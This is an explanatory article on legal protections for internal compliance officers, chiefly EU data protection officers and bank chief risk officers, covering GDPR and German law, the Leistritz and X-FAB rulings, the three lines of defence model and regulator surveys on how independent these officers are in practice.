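# Legally protected internal officers: data protection officers, bank chief risk officers and proposed AI safety officers

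## What is a legally protected internal officer?

A legally protected internal officer (or protected officer) is an employee or contractor in a post that the law requires. The company may not freely instruct, penalise or remove this person. One example is the data protection officer (DPO), whom many organisations must appoint under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to monitor and advise on their handling of personal data. Another is a bank's chief risk officer (CRO), the senior executive who heads the risk management function and is independent of the units that take the risks. Some laws and proposals now describe comparable roles at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

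A company with such an officer pays someone to object to its plans. An ordinary employer can stop the objections by leaving her out of meetings, cutting her staff or firing her. Usually it doesn't need to do any of these things, because she knows it could. Fajgielski (2023), in *The Termination of the Employment Contract of a Data Protection Officer*, says the GDPR limits dismissal because an officer who fears for her job will do her work differently.

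Lawyers call the remedy functional independence. The officer stays on the company's payroll, but the company may not tell her how to do her tasks or penalize her for doing them. The protection covers only those tasks, so she can still lose her job for stealing, harassing colleagues or neglecting her duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2022 that the GDPR's ban on dismissing DPOs for doing their work serves to preserve their functional independence and does not govern the whole employment relationship.

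### The legal tools

Laws protect these officers mainly through seven tools. Few laws use all seven, and the same tool can be strong in one law and weak in another.

Everything else depends on a required post. If the company may abolish the job, it has no need to dismiss the person in it. Germany's data protection statute of 1977 obliged a private company to appoint an officer in writing, within a month of starting operations, once it regularly had at least five employees processing personal data by automated means. For banks, the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) calls for a permanent internal audit function. (The Basel Committee is the international body of bank supervisors that writes common standards and guidance.)

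Freedom from instructions means that the company may not tell the officer what to conclude or which files not to examine. The GDPR bans any instruction about how a data protection officer (DPO) carries out her tasks. The ban does not give the officer power to instruct the company.

Limits on removal vary the most. The GDPR forbids dismissing a data protection officer for performing her tasks, so a company that wants to remove her has to give another reason, and somebody has to determine whether it is the real one. Fajgielski accepts that companies may invent a pretext and relies on the data protection authority to assess the reason and, if necessary, impose a fine. German law also requires just cause, meaning a serious reason, whatever the employer's motive, and a court will examine that reason if the officer disputes it. Banking rules tend to regulate who decides. Under the Basel principles,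 the board or its risk committee approves a CRO's dismissal, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023). Another method is a fixed term, which the Reserve Bank of India will ordinarily require for heads of risk, compliance and internal audit from January 2027, according to caalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026).

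A reporting line to the top lets an officer deliver bad news without going through the managers it concerns. Its value depends heavily on who is at the top. A DPO reports to the highest level of management, who may well have approved the plan she objects to. A bank's head of internal audit can go to the board of directors and its audit committee, and so reaches the supervisory board function, the part of the governing body that oversees the executives but does not run the business.

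Guaranteed resources make it harder for an organisation to weaken its officer by gradually underfunding her work. The GDPR requires the organisation to give its DPO the resources she needs for her tasks, access to personal data and processing operations, and the means to keep her expertise current. However, a company can argue for years about what she needs. Under the Basel Committee's guidance on internal audit, a board that approves the annual audit plan also accepts that the auditors will have a budget to carry it out.

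The ban on conflicting duties is meant to stop officers from checking their own work. Fajgielski gives the example of a company's IT manager, who cannot also be its DPO because she would be monitoring systems that she runs. In *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018), Bahrain's central bank ruled out "dual hatting", so a bank's finance chief, operating chief or chief auditor could not also serve as its CRO.

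Finally, contact with a regulator lets the officer talk to someone the company does not employ. The German statute of 1977 allowed the officer to consult the supervisory authority in cases of doubt and required the authority to support her when she did. This is weaker than a duty to report violations, since the officer decides whether to contact the authority, but a manager who overrides her still has to consider that she might.

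None of the seven obliges the company to take the officer's advice.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies use the three lines model, also called the three lines of defence, to describe where these officers fit. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. In this model, business units manage the risks they take, a separate function monitors those risks, and internal audit checks the work of both and reports to the board.

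At a bank that sells mortgages, for example, the first line is the loan officers, who verify each applicant's income and turn away people who could not repay. The second line is the risk department, which limits how much the bank will lend against a given income, tracks the total, and raises the problem with the sales managers when too many loans exceed the limit. The third line is the internal auditors. Some months later, they pull two hundred files from the archive to check whether the loan officers verified the incomes and whether the risk department noticed when they had not.

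The CRO heads the second line, but the DPO's place is less obvious. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, puts legal and compliance staff in the second line if they advise the business and have no decision-making power. By that test, the DPO belongs there too. But in this model the second line is part of management, and the DPO takes no instructions from management about her tasks. In that respect, she looks more like an internal auditor.

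Internal audit also acts as a backstop for the CRO. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the head of internal audit should tell the board about any serious disagreement between the risk department and senior executives over how much risk the bank is running, if nobody from the risk department has done so.

Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, found that second-line staff were often too close to the profit-seeking staff they monitored and often lacked the expertise to challenge them. Citing earlier research on banks, Schuett adds that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business units choose to show them. A rule against dismissal fixes none of these problems, so a protected CRO may still, for example, not understand the product.

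The model is nevertheless very popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of the respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He considers its popularity weak evidence in its favour, because companies may keep it out of habit. He also considers its failure to prevent past scandals weak evidence against it, because the companies involved may have applied it badly. In 2022, he found no public information suggesting that the big technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted the model, although the big technology companies did have internal audit departments.

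Many AI companies had safety, ethics or policy teams. Schuett advised against using them as a second line of defense, partly because their members rarely saw risk management as their responsibility. These teams also differ legally from protected officers, because a company that sets up a team voluntarily can close it, as several technology companies have done.

Whistleblowers and outside auditors resemble protected officers. Anyone who reports wrongdoing can be a whistleblower, and the law protects the act of reporting without creating a post. Outside auditors work for a different organisation, so the company cannot discipline them as it would employees. But they see the company only at intervals, depend on it for sensitive material, and may lack context. Arndorfer and Minto propose treating outside auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line of defence, with closer ties to internal audit.

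### Survival, security and influence

A mandate can "work" in at least three senses. Survival means the post continues to exist. Security means its holder is safe from reprisal. Influence means the company decides differently because of her.

A legal duty to have a DPO does not by itself protect the person who holds the post. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its DPO in July 2018, about five months after she started, because it planned to restructure and give the work to an outside provider. Leistritz would still have had a DPO, but the German courts held the dismissal invalid because restructuring was not a just cause. Fajgielski has some sympathy for the employer. He thinks that where national law sets no stricter rule, a company should be free to choose between an employee and a contractor, which would protect the function but not the person performing it.

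An officer can have the other two and still lack influence. A supermarket chain, for example, might have a DPO who has held the post for five years. Each spring the chain plans a new use of its loyalty-card data that its lawyers consider defensible, and it gives her all the documents three months before launch. This year it plans to sell shopping histories to an insurer, and she writes eleven pages against it. The chief executive listens to her for half an hour, disagrees, has his reasons recorded in the minutes, and launches in June. Nobody demotes her, and she gets the same pay rise as everyone else. Her memos have lately become shorter, after she objected to five plans in five years and changed none of them.

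An inspector who looked at her contract, her budget and her reporting line would find nothing wrong. Scholars call this pattern symbolic compliance: a company adopts the offices and procedures that a law asks for without changing the decisions that the law was meant to change. (The chain may, of course, have been right all five times. An officer without influence and an officer with bad judgement leave much the same paper trail.)

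An internal team can also have influence without legal protection. A team that a company sets up voluntarily may be able to stop a launch with one phone call if its head has the chief executive's trust, but it may cease to exist when that chief executive leaves.

The three outcomes differ in how easy they are to observe. Researchers can measure survival by counting posts. Court cases and surveys give evidence of security, but an officer who never objects to anything will also look very secure. To measure influence, a researcher would have to know what the company would have done without the officer, which companies seldom record. Researchers can therefore have good evidence of survival under a mandate long before they know whether the mandate changed a decision.

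### Where the two roles came from

The role of company data protection officer originated in West Germany in the 1970s, out of worries about computers. *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977* (Riccardi, 1983) describes the law's slow development. The state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970. As late as 1971, the federal government officially held that existing laws protected privacy well enough, though the federal parliament had already declared that it wanted general rules. West Germany promulgated the Act on 1 February 1977. It met with more scepticism than satisfaction, and even its supporters called it only an acceptable compromise.

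The 1977 Act already contained many of the modern provisions. Besides requiring the post and giving the officer a line to the regulator, it placed her directly under the head of the company, freed her from instructions in applying her expertise, obliged the company to support her, and prohibited disadvantaging her for doing her tasks. The provision on her appointment did not include a just-cause rule or expressly forbid conflicting duties. She had to *ensure* that the company complied, not just monitor and advise. When a company processed data for its own purposes, the state authority investigated if an affected person made a reasoned complaint, which left most of the routine checking to the officer.

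The bank chief risk officer (CRO) has a different history, beginning as a management job that regulators adopted and strengthened after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee had issued governance guidance in 2006, but its later summary of the main points covered the board's role in strategy, clear lines of responsibility, pay and opaque operations, without mentioning a CRO. Arndorfer and Minto describe calls after the crisis for a legal duty to appoint one, and cite a 2010 European Commission paper in which the Commission complained that risk managers lacked the authority to curb risk-takers. The Basel Committee's principles of the same year called for an independent risk function with "a chief risk officer or equivalent", according to CLMR's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Releases Principles For Enhancing Corporate Governance*. In 2015 the Committee replaced those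 principles with *Corporate governance principles for banks*, which added the three lines of defence.

These principles are guidelines. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* explains that member countries have agreed to implement the standards in full, but that guidelines supplement the standards and are not covered by the programme that checks each country's adoption. A bank's CRO is therefore a protected officer, in the sense defined above, only where national or European law makes her one.

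## How does the GDPR protect data protection officers?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) deals with data protection officers (DPOs) in three articles. Article 37 covers who must appoint a DPO, Article 38 covers the DPO's position in the organisation, and Article 39 covers the DPO's tasks. These articles have applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. National parliaments may give DPOs more job protection than the GDPR does, and Germany's parliament has done so.

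The articles bind both controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for its clients. Either may have to appoint a DPO, and both then have the same obligations to that officer.

### Who must appoint one

Every public authority needs a DPO, except courts acting as courts. So does any organisation whose core activities require it to monitor people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or consist of handling especially sensitive data on a large scale, such as health records or criminal convictions. A hospital needs one, as does an advertising network that follows people across websites. A bakery that keeps wage records for nine employees does not, because payroll is not one of its core activities. Cases in between are open to argument, since the GDPR's three articles on DPOs define neither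 "core activities" nor "large scale".

Anyone else can choose whether to appoint a DPO, unless national law requires one. A group of companies can share a DPO if every establishment can easily reach her. The company must choose her for her professional qualities, especially her expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. It must publish her contact details and send them to the regulator.

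She may be an employee or an outside contractor, and Article 37 treats the two as equivalent.

### What the company owes her

Under Article 38, the company must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data. A company that first shows her a new product the day before launch breaches this duty, even if it listens to her. The company must also give her the resources and access she needs for her tasks, and it may not instruct her on how to carry them out.

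The GDPR bans companies from dismissing or penalising a DPO "for performing" her tasks, so the ban depends on the company's motive. The regulation does not define "dismissed" or "penalised". In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the words their everyday meaning and read them broadly. They cover any decision that ends the DPO's duties, puts her at a disadvantage or punishes her, if the decision relates to her tasks. On that reading, a company that withheld a DPO's bonus because she wrote a critical memo would break the rule even if she kept her job. The Court also held that the ban protects both employees and contractors.

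A DPO hired as an outside contractor may get less protection in practice. The GDPR's three articles on DPOs set no minimum term, so a company could hire her for twelve months and then not renew the contract. If it let her go because of her objections, she could argue that it had disadvantaged her for performing her tasks. But she would have to show that this was the reason, and a company that lets a contract lapse doesn't have to give one.

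The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. Anyone whose data the company handles may contact her about it, and she must keep her work confidential as far as EU or national law requires. She may have other duties, but the company must make sure that they do not create a conflict of interests. For a part-time DPO, this rule can matter as much as the ban on dismissal.

### What she does, and what she cannot do

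Article 39 lists the DPO's minimum tasks. She informs and advises the company and its staff about their legal duties. She monitors whether they comply with the law and the company's own policies, including how the company assigns responsibilities, trains staff and carries out related audits. She cooperates with the regulator and serves as its contact point. She must also take account of risk, so she can reasonably spend much more time on a face recognition system than on the staff newsletter.

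The data protection officer also has a role in data protection impact assessments, the written analyses that the GDPR requires before an organisation starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. She gives advice "where requested" and monitors how the company carries out the assessment. The company writes the assessment and decides whether to ask for her advice, and the GDPR does not give her the task of deciding whether it is adequate. Article 38 still requires the company to involve her, so a company that never asks is in a weak legal position.

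A data protection officer cannot veto the company's decisions, and Articles 37 to 39 do not require the company to record why it overrode her. She can consult the regulator, which has powers she lacks, on any matter where she thinks it appropriate.

The GDPR also does not protect a data protection officer from dismissal for reasons unrelated to her tasks. Dismissals in a reorganisation are hard to judge, because a company can nearly always find a business reason to reorganise, and the officer who loses her job may have been raising objections.

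### The stricter German rule

Germany deals with this by asking a different question. Section 6(4) of the *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, does not depend on the employer's motive. It contains three separate protections:

- The organisation may remove the DPO from her post only for just cause.
- It may end her employment only for just cause.
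- For one year after she stops being DPO, it still needs just cause to end her employment.

The Act borrows its demanding standard of just cause from section 626 of the German Civil Code. After weighing the interests of both sides, there must be facts that make it unreasonable to expect the employer to keep the person on even until the end of her notice period. In *9 AZR 383/19* (2023), Germany's Federal Labour Court (the Bundesarbeitsgericht) said that a DPO gives just cause for removal if, for example, she betrays secrets, persistently neglects her monitoring duties, or no longer has the expertise or reliability that the job requires.

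The first two protections are separate because a DPO usually holds both the office and an ordinary job, and a company can remove her from the office while keeping her in the job. The one-year rule continues to protect her job after she leaves the office. Without it, a company that had removed its DPO from office, or persuaded her to step down, could dismiss her the next day on the same terms as any other employee.

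Section 6 was written for public bodies, but Section 38 extends this part of it to private companies and widens the duty to appoint a DPO. A German company needs a DPO if, as a rule, it constantly employs at least 20 people in the automated processing of personal data, which in an office can mean nearly everyone with a computer. A company of any size needs one if its processing requires an impact assessment, or if it processes personal data commercially to pass them on or for market research.

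The special protection applies only where the law makes the appointment mandatory. A firm with twelve such employees that appoints a DPO voluntarily can remove her on any ground the GDPR allows. The threshold was ten such employees until November 2019, when an amendment raised it to 20. DPOs at companies with 10 to 19 then kept their special protection only if the law required their appointment for another reason.

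The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 223/19* (2019), a case under the previous version of the Act, that the special protection also ends when the number of employees drops below the threshold. The year of after-protection starts then, so a shrinking company cannot dismiss its DPO at once, but it can do so much sooner than if it had stayed the same size.

German law also gives the DPO some protection for her files. If she comes across information that someone in the organisation could refuse to testify about because of their profession, she can refuse too. The authorities may not seize any of her documents that this right covers. She must also keep secret the identity of people who bring her complaints, unless they release her from the duty.

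Both sections were still in the Act in December 2025, when Berlin's data protection authority (the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit) published a new edition, *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (2025).

### Leistritz: may a country go further than the GDPR?

Leistritz dismissed its DPO in a restructuring, and the case reached the EU's highest court. The DPO, called LH in the judgment, had also been the company's head of legal affairs, and Leistritz planned to outsource both jobs. She won at first instance, and the regional labour court, the Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg (2020), dismissed the company's appeal.

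The next court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, was unsure whether the GDPR's own rule on dismissing DPOs left room for a stricter national one. Most German legal writers thought that the just-cause rule was employment law, in which the EU had no power to legislate. A minority thought that the rule conflicted with the GDPR, and pointed out that it puts economic pressure on a company to keep a DPO for years once it has appointed her. If the minority was right, the German court would have had to decide for Leistritz.

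The Court of Justice held that the GDPR permits the stricter rule, based on the division of powers between the EU and its members. The EU adopted the GDPR under its power to regulate data protection. When an employer may end a contract is mostly a matter of social policy, where the EU can set minimum standards and member states can protect workers better. The GDPR's own ban on dismissal limits member states in that area only as far as necessary to keep the DPO functionally independent. A member state may therefore require just cause even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks.

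The Court added that national protection may not undermine the aims of the GDPR. It would do so if it prevented a company from dismissing a DPO who had lost the professional qualities she needed or who failed to do her tasks as the GDPR requires. Without this limit, strong job protection could keep a bad officer in post at the expense of the people whose data she is supposed to protect. German law already treated a loss of expertise as just cause for dismissal.

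In August 2022, just over four years after LH's dismissal, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 225/20* (2022) that the German rule met this condition and was compatible with the German constitution. The rule restricts an employer's freedom to run its business, but the court found the restriction proportionate. It also held that an employer that has given a DPO only ordinary notice cannot make the dismissal valid by later showing that it had just cause.

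### A worked example

Suppose a furniture retailer has 140 employees who process customer and staff data. Its privacy unit has three people, including the DPO. In March the board decides to close the unit in June and hire a consultancy, which will supply a DPO at half the cost. The DPO gets three months' notice. Nobody has complained about her work, and the board minutes mention only the cost.

The plan is lawful under the GDPR alone, assuming the retailer needs a DPO. The consultancy can fill the role on a service contract, and the company is dismissing the DPO to save money, a reason unconnected with her tasks. She may have the same rights under ordinary employment law as any employee who loses her job in a reorganisation, but being the DPO gives her no additional protection here.

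Now suppose that she had sent the board a memo in February saying that its plan to sell customer data was illegal. The timing would look suspicious. If the memo was the real reason for closing the unit, the GDPR forbids the dismissal. But the minutes still give cost as the only reason, and the saving is real, so she has to persuade a court or a regulator that the board would have kept the unit if she had said nothing. The people who know whether that is true all work for her employer, and Articles 37 to 39 contain no presumption in her favour.

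In Germany, she would not need to prove anything about the memo. The retailer has well over 20 people processing data, so it must appoint a DPO and the special protection applies. The company has to show just cause, and the courts in Leistritz had already found that this sort of restructuring did not qualify, so the notice is void. She stays employed and stays DPO, and if the retailer has already signed with the consultancy, it has to pay for both. Moving her to another job and giving the title to the consultancy would not help, because removing her as DPO also requires just cause. The company can wait for her to leave or offer her money to do so.

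The two systems give the same answer for some other reasons:

| Why the company ends her contract | Under the GDPR alone | Under German law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She objected to a data sale | Unlawful | Void |
| It is outsourcing her work | Lawful, if that is the real reason | Void |
| She stole a large sum | Lawful | Lawful, if the company dismisses her without notice |
| She no longer has the expertise | Lawful | Lawful, if the loss amounts to just cause |

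Under the German rule, a retailer that really wants to save money and has no quarrel with its DPO thus loses the saving, just as an employer that wants to be rid of her does. In return, no one has to establish the employer's real motive. An employer that knows the rule may also decide to use a contractor as its DPO from the start. The protections for employment contracts do not cover contractors, although the rule on removal from the post is not limited to employees.

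### X-FAB Dresden: when does another job disqualify a DPO?

The second ruling concerned X-FAB Dresden, a company that wanted to keep its DPO. The DPO, called FC in the judgment, also chaired the company's works council, the body that employees elect to represent them to management. In June 2015, X-FAB, its parent company and its German sister companies each appointed him DPO so that the whole group would follow the same standard.

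According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's judgment, Thuringia's data protection authority wrote to the parent company in September 2017 that a works council chair might not be reliable enough for the post. The company defended him, citing a 2011 decision of the same court that it read as allowing one person to hold both posts. In November the authority replied that the appointment had never been valid and that the company had been without a DPO for more than two years. It said it would appoint one itself after a deadline in January and warned of a fine of up to €50,000. A week later the companies removed FC. They repeated the removal on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, in case the first one was invalid.

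FC kept his job but sued to be reinstated as DPO, and two German courts ruled in his favour. The Bundesarbeitsgericht then asked the Court of Justice whether Germany could require just cause for removing a DPO from the post, as well as for ending the DPO's contract. It also asked when another role creates a conflict of interests.

In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice answered the first question as it had in *Leistritz*, but added that a national rule may not keep in post a DPO whose conflict of interests prevents her from working independently. On the second question, it held that a DPO may not have other duties that lead her to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because she has to review those decisions independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at the company's organisation, rules and internal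 policies.

The test depends on the decisions a person makes, so a job title alone reveals little about whether they would pass. A marketing director who chooses which customer data to buy would fail. An employee who enters orders into a database that others designed would probably pass. LH at Leistritz was both head of legal affairs and DPO, a common combination in smaller companies, and the German court did not ask the Court of Justice whether the two roles were compatible. Under the later test, their compatibility would depend on whether she decided what the company did with data or only advised on it.

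In June 2023 the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's federal labour court, ruled that X-FAB had just cause to remove FC as data protection officer (DPO) because he also chaired the works council. A works council decides which employee data it needs from the employer for its statutory work and how to use it, and to that extent determines the purposes and means of processing. The chair takes part in those decisions and represents the council in carrying them out. The court concluded that FC could not independently monitor the same processing as DPO. It left open whether an ordinary member of a works council could be DPO.

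The court applied the law in force before the GDPR, because the valid removal dated from 2017, but held that the standard for conflicts had been the same then. It rejected the regulator's claim that FC had never been DPO, because a conflict is a reason to end an appointment but does not cancel it retroactively. It also held that an overlap counts as a conflict only if it is serious enough to call the DPO's independence into question, since the law allows an employee to be DPO, and an employee will always have to monitor her own workplace and sometimes the results of her own advice.

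The judgment's headnote states without qualification that the roles of works council chair and data protection officer are incompatible. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's press release, *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), says only that they "typically" conflict. That wording fits better with the case-by-case assessment that the Court of Justice asked for, though the reasoning seems to apply to almost any works council chair.

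A company could try to get rid of a protected DPO by giving her a management role and then removing her as DPO because the two roles conflict. The GDPR makes the company responsible for preventing conflicts, so she could argue that it should take back the management role and let her remain DPO. Neither court had to decide this in X-FAB. The company knew that FC chaired the works council when it appointed him, and two and a half years later it lawfully removed him for that reason. Nothing suggests bad faith, since the regulator compelled the company to act and employees, not managers, choose the works council.

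Under section 40(6) of the German Act, regulators may also demand that a private organisation dismiss a DPO who lacks the necessary expertise or has a serious conflict of interests.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht decided *9 AZR 621/19* (2023) on the same day as X-FAB. A public body in Saxony had removed a man who had been its DPO since 2004. The role took up about half his working time and earned him an extra €100 a month before tax. When the GDPR arrived, the state regulator had advised public bodies in general to adapt or revoke old appointments. The court held that this general advice did not justify removing him and that the GDPR had not automatically ended his appointment. It confirmed that the just-cause rule for removal was compatible with EU law and set aside the appeal court's judgment, which had applied a Saxon law with no such rule.

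The employer had also argued that the man had a conflict of interest, because his main job was advising on software and he handled citizens' financial data himself. The Bundesarbeitsgericht could not tell from the facts before it whether the removal was valid, so it sent the case back to the appeal court nearly five years after he had lost the post.

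## How independent are data protection officers in practice?

The GDPR forbids companies to instruct or punish their data protection officers (DPOs), but outsiders can rarely see whether companies obey. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities in the European Economic Area tried to find out, mostly by asking questions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which these regulators coordinate, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

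### The 2023 inquiry

The authorities wrote to 42,875 organisations and 19,087 DPOs. Of these, 15,108 organisations (35%) and 2,382 DPOs (12%) completed the questionnaire. The statistics exclude Poland because it already had investigations running and used its own questions.

The national exercises differed a lot. Belgium, Spain and the Netherlands contacted every DPO whose details they had on file, while Austria questioned eleven banks. One authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257. The EDPB gave each authority equal weight, so its figures describe a typical country and may be some way off the share of all respondents. ("Country" is loose here, since Bavaria and the EU's own institutions each count as one.)

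Most of the replies came from organisations. An organisation that tells its regulator that it instructs its DPO is admitting a breach, so such admissions are more credible than denials. Organisations also gave more favourable answers than DPOs did. On average, 61% of organisations said that they followed their DPO's opinions very well, but only 47% of DPOs said so. Similarly, 55% of organisations said that the DPO always had enough information to do the job, compared with 40% of DPOs. Some of this gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities surveyed only one of the two groups.

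Answers about compliance were also more positive in formal investigations than in anonymous mass surveys. The organisations under investigation may have been better run, or more careful about what they wrote.

Twelve organisations admitted that they had no data protection officer although the law required one. The European Data Protection Board thought it highly unlikely that these were the only ones.

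### Instructions and reprisals

In the median country, 14% of respondents said that their DPO received instructions about how to do the job. The figure was above 20% in eight countries and reached 35% in one. The GDPR bans such instructions, so it is surprising that so many organisations reported them. One authority saw a general failure to understand that the DPO is an independent adviser, and organisations unaware of the ban would have had no reason to hide a breach. Others may have counted harmless requests as instructions, such as a request for an opinion by Friday. The common questionnaire had no space for explanations.

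Reports of dismissal or other penalties were rare in the inquiry, ranging from none in some countries to 4.35% in the country with the highest rate. These figures may be too low, because the questionnaire went to employers and would not have reached a DPO who had lost her job.

Employers can also put pressure on DPOs without dismissing them. One authority pointed out that a DPO may hesitate to criticise an employer that controls her budget, for fear of cuts. In the median country, only 47% of the DPOs who had a budget managed it independently.

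The inquiry suggests that open retaliation is uncommon, but it cannot show how many DPOs hold back. The EDPB recommended that DPOs should be able to collect evidence when someone interferes with their independence. This would help them prove why the employer acted, which is the hardest part of a claim under the GDPR.

### Time, money and second jobs

A DPO can have job security and still lack the time to do her work. In the median country, 46% of DPOs worked full time. The share who considered their resources sufficient ranged from 38% to 100% across countries. Public bodies, nearly all of which must have a DPO, did worse. Where authorities questioned only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered their resources sufficient, compared with 66% where authorities questioned only public bodies. Several authorities also worried that DPOs without deputies have nobody to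 cover for them when they fall ill.

A later French survey shows how few resources DPOs can have. In *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, reports on 2,390 DPOs who answered an online questionnaire in November 2025. Of these, 77% worked alone and 66% had no budget. Among those who were employees, including some shared by several organisations, 85% did the job part time, and 60% gave it a quarter of their working time or less, which is under nine hours in a 35-hour week.

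Afpa, the public training agency that ran the survey, scored the respondents on their time, resources, experience and expertise and on the size of their organisation. It then sorted them into three groups:

| | Occasional DPOs | Intermediate DPOs | Professional DPOs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of respondents | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Have a budget | 4% | 35% | 93% |
| Have a team | 11% | 21% | 53% |
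| Spend at least 75% of their time on the role | 2% | 23% | 71% |
| Work where there are 1,000 or more staff | 8% | 23% | 69% |
| Take part in their organisation's AI projects | 43% | 58% | 72% |

Most of these differences follow from how Afpa built the groups. The exception is the last row, which suggests that organisations involve well-resourced DPOs more often, though this may be because large organisations have more meetings to invite them to.

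About 6% of France's 38,000 designated DPOs took part in the survey. Afpa calls the sample representative, partly because the respondents closely resemble those of the 2024 survey, but this could also mean that the same kind of DPO answers every year. DPOs who rarely think about their role are unlikely to fill in a long form about it, so actual conditions may be worse than reported. The published results do not cover instructions or reprisals.

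These part-time DPOs have other work, some of which conflicts with the role. Up to 15 of the authorities in the 2023 inquiry reported likely conflicts of interest or other risks to DPOs' independence. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said their DPO belonged to the highest level of management. In the median country, 17% said their DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data, the kind of duty the Court of Justice ruled out in X-FAB.

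A third of respondents in the median country said that the DPO drafted and carried out impact assessments. Under the regulators' guidelines, the DPO should advise on whether the organisation has done the assessment correctly, so a DPO who writes it has to review her own work. One authority found law firms that served as a client's DPO and might also represent that client in court over data protection. Most of these conflicts can arise without bad faith, because when only one person in an organisation understands the GDPR, colleagues will bring that person the GDPR work.

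### How much do organisations listen?

The GDPR gives DPOs direct access to top management, but many rarely use it. Respondents most often said that the DPO was expected to report to top management once or twice a year. On average, 17% said the DPO was not expected to do so at all, and three authorities found DPOs who were expected to report to lower managers instead. Two reports a year may be enough at a small housing association, but at a company that launches something every week, most of the DPO's objections would arrive after the launch.

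Organisations also consulted their DPOs inconsistently. In the median country, 23% of respondents said the organisation always consulted its DPO on data protection issues, and another 28% said it did so at least three-quarters of the time.

Respondents were much more positive about whether organisations followed the DPO's advice. In the median country, 54% said that the organisation followed it very well and 36% said well. These figures could mean that DPOs are unusually persuasive, or that they recommend only what they have learned their managers will accept.

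Only 35% of respondents in the median country said that the organisation always recorded its reasons for departing from the DPO's advice, and 21% did not know or would not say. Without a record, nobody can later check how often the organisation rejected the DPO's advice, or on what issues.

AI projects are a good test of whether organisations involve their DPOs in new plans. In the French survey, 42% of DPOs whose organisations used AI or planned to do so said they were rarely or never involved, and 40% had trouble getting involved early enough. Not all of these organisations were breaking the law, since only 58% of the AI systems in use were known to process personal data. The DPOs want a larger role, and 71% would like to monitor compliance with the EU's AI Act, which does not mention DPOs.

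The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results of the 2023 inquiry "encouraging" but acknowledged that too many DPOs still lacked proper conditions. Ten data protection authorities had a positive or satisfactory impression overall, while four considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient.

A regulator can fine an organisation that breaks the rules on DPOs up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Ten of the participating authorities had enforced the rules before the inquiry. Belgium's authority had issued eight decisions since April 2020, including some about independence, conflicts of interest and failure to report to top management. But much enforcement dealt with failure to appoint a DPO. France, for example, ordered 22 municipalities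 to appoint one in May 2022. The Dutch authority had mentioned the DPO's position in several fines, mostly as an aggravating or secondary matter, and had never issued a decision about it alone. A missing DPO is easier to detect because a regulator can look up whether an organisation has registered one, whereas it has to read internal correspondence to find out whether anyone listens to the DPO.

The CNIL has also tried to persuade companies that they benefit from having a DPO. In *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025), it concluded from an earlier survey with 3,625 respondents that the role is often profitable, particularly at companies with a positive approach to compliance. These may be well-run companies that would have been successful without a DPO.

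### Two accounts from inside companies

Researchers can't learn much from surveys about why some officers have influence and others don't. That requires long interviews, and the two best-known bodies of fieldwork on corporate privacy reach rather different conclusions.

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They chose people whom others in the field regarded as leaders. They found that officers in the United States and Germany had access to senior executives, took part in strategy and had privacy staff inside the business units. Officers in France and Spain focused more on satisfying formal requirements and had less say in what the company did.

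At the time, German law already required and protected DPOs, while no general American law required or protected privacy officers. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the strength of the American officers largely to a regulator with a broad and unpredictable power to punish unfair practices, laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches, and the bad publicity that followed. Executives faced a risk they did not understand, and the privacy officer could explain it. On this evidence, an officer can have influence without a legal mandate. The mandate may still have helped in Germany, but the five countries differ in too many other ways to tell.

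For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other designers of technology products, along with lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Many of the designers took privacy to mean giving users notice or keeping data secure, and it barely affected their designs. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), he used internal documents and interviews with scores of technology workers. He argued that companies had turned privacy law into a routine of forms and assessments that allowed data-intensive products to go ahead, often with the help of privacy staff who sincerely believed they were protecting users.

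The two accounts could both be true of the same company. A chief privacy officer may have influence with the board and describe it honestly to an interviewer, while an engineer at the company has never met her. Waldman presented his 2018 findings as parallel to Bamberger and Mulligan's. The two samples are also skewed in opposite directions, since officers whom their peers admire are likely to have more influence than average, and technology companies that depend on personal data have more reason than most to resist it.

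Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman about flexible law. They think broad standards can give a capable officer room to push for more than the legal minimum, while Waldman thinks such standards let the company decide what compliance means.

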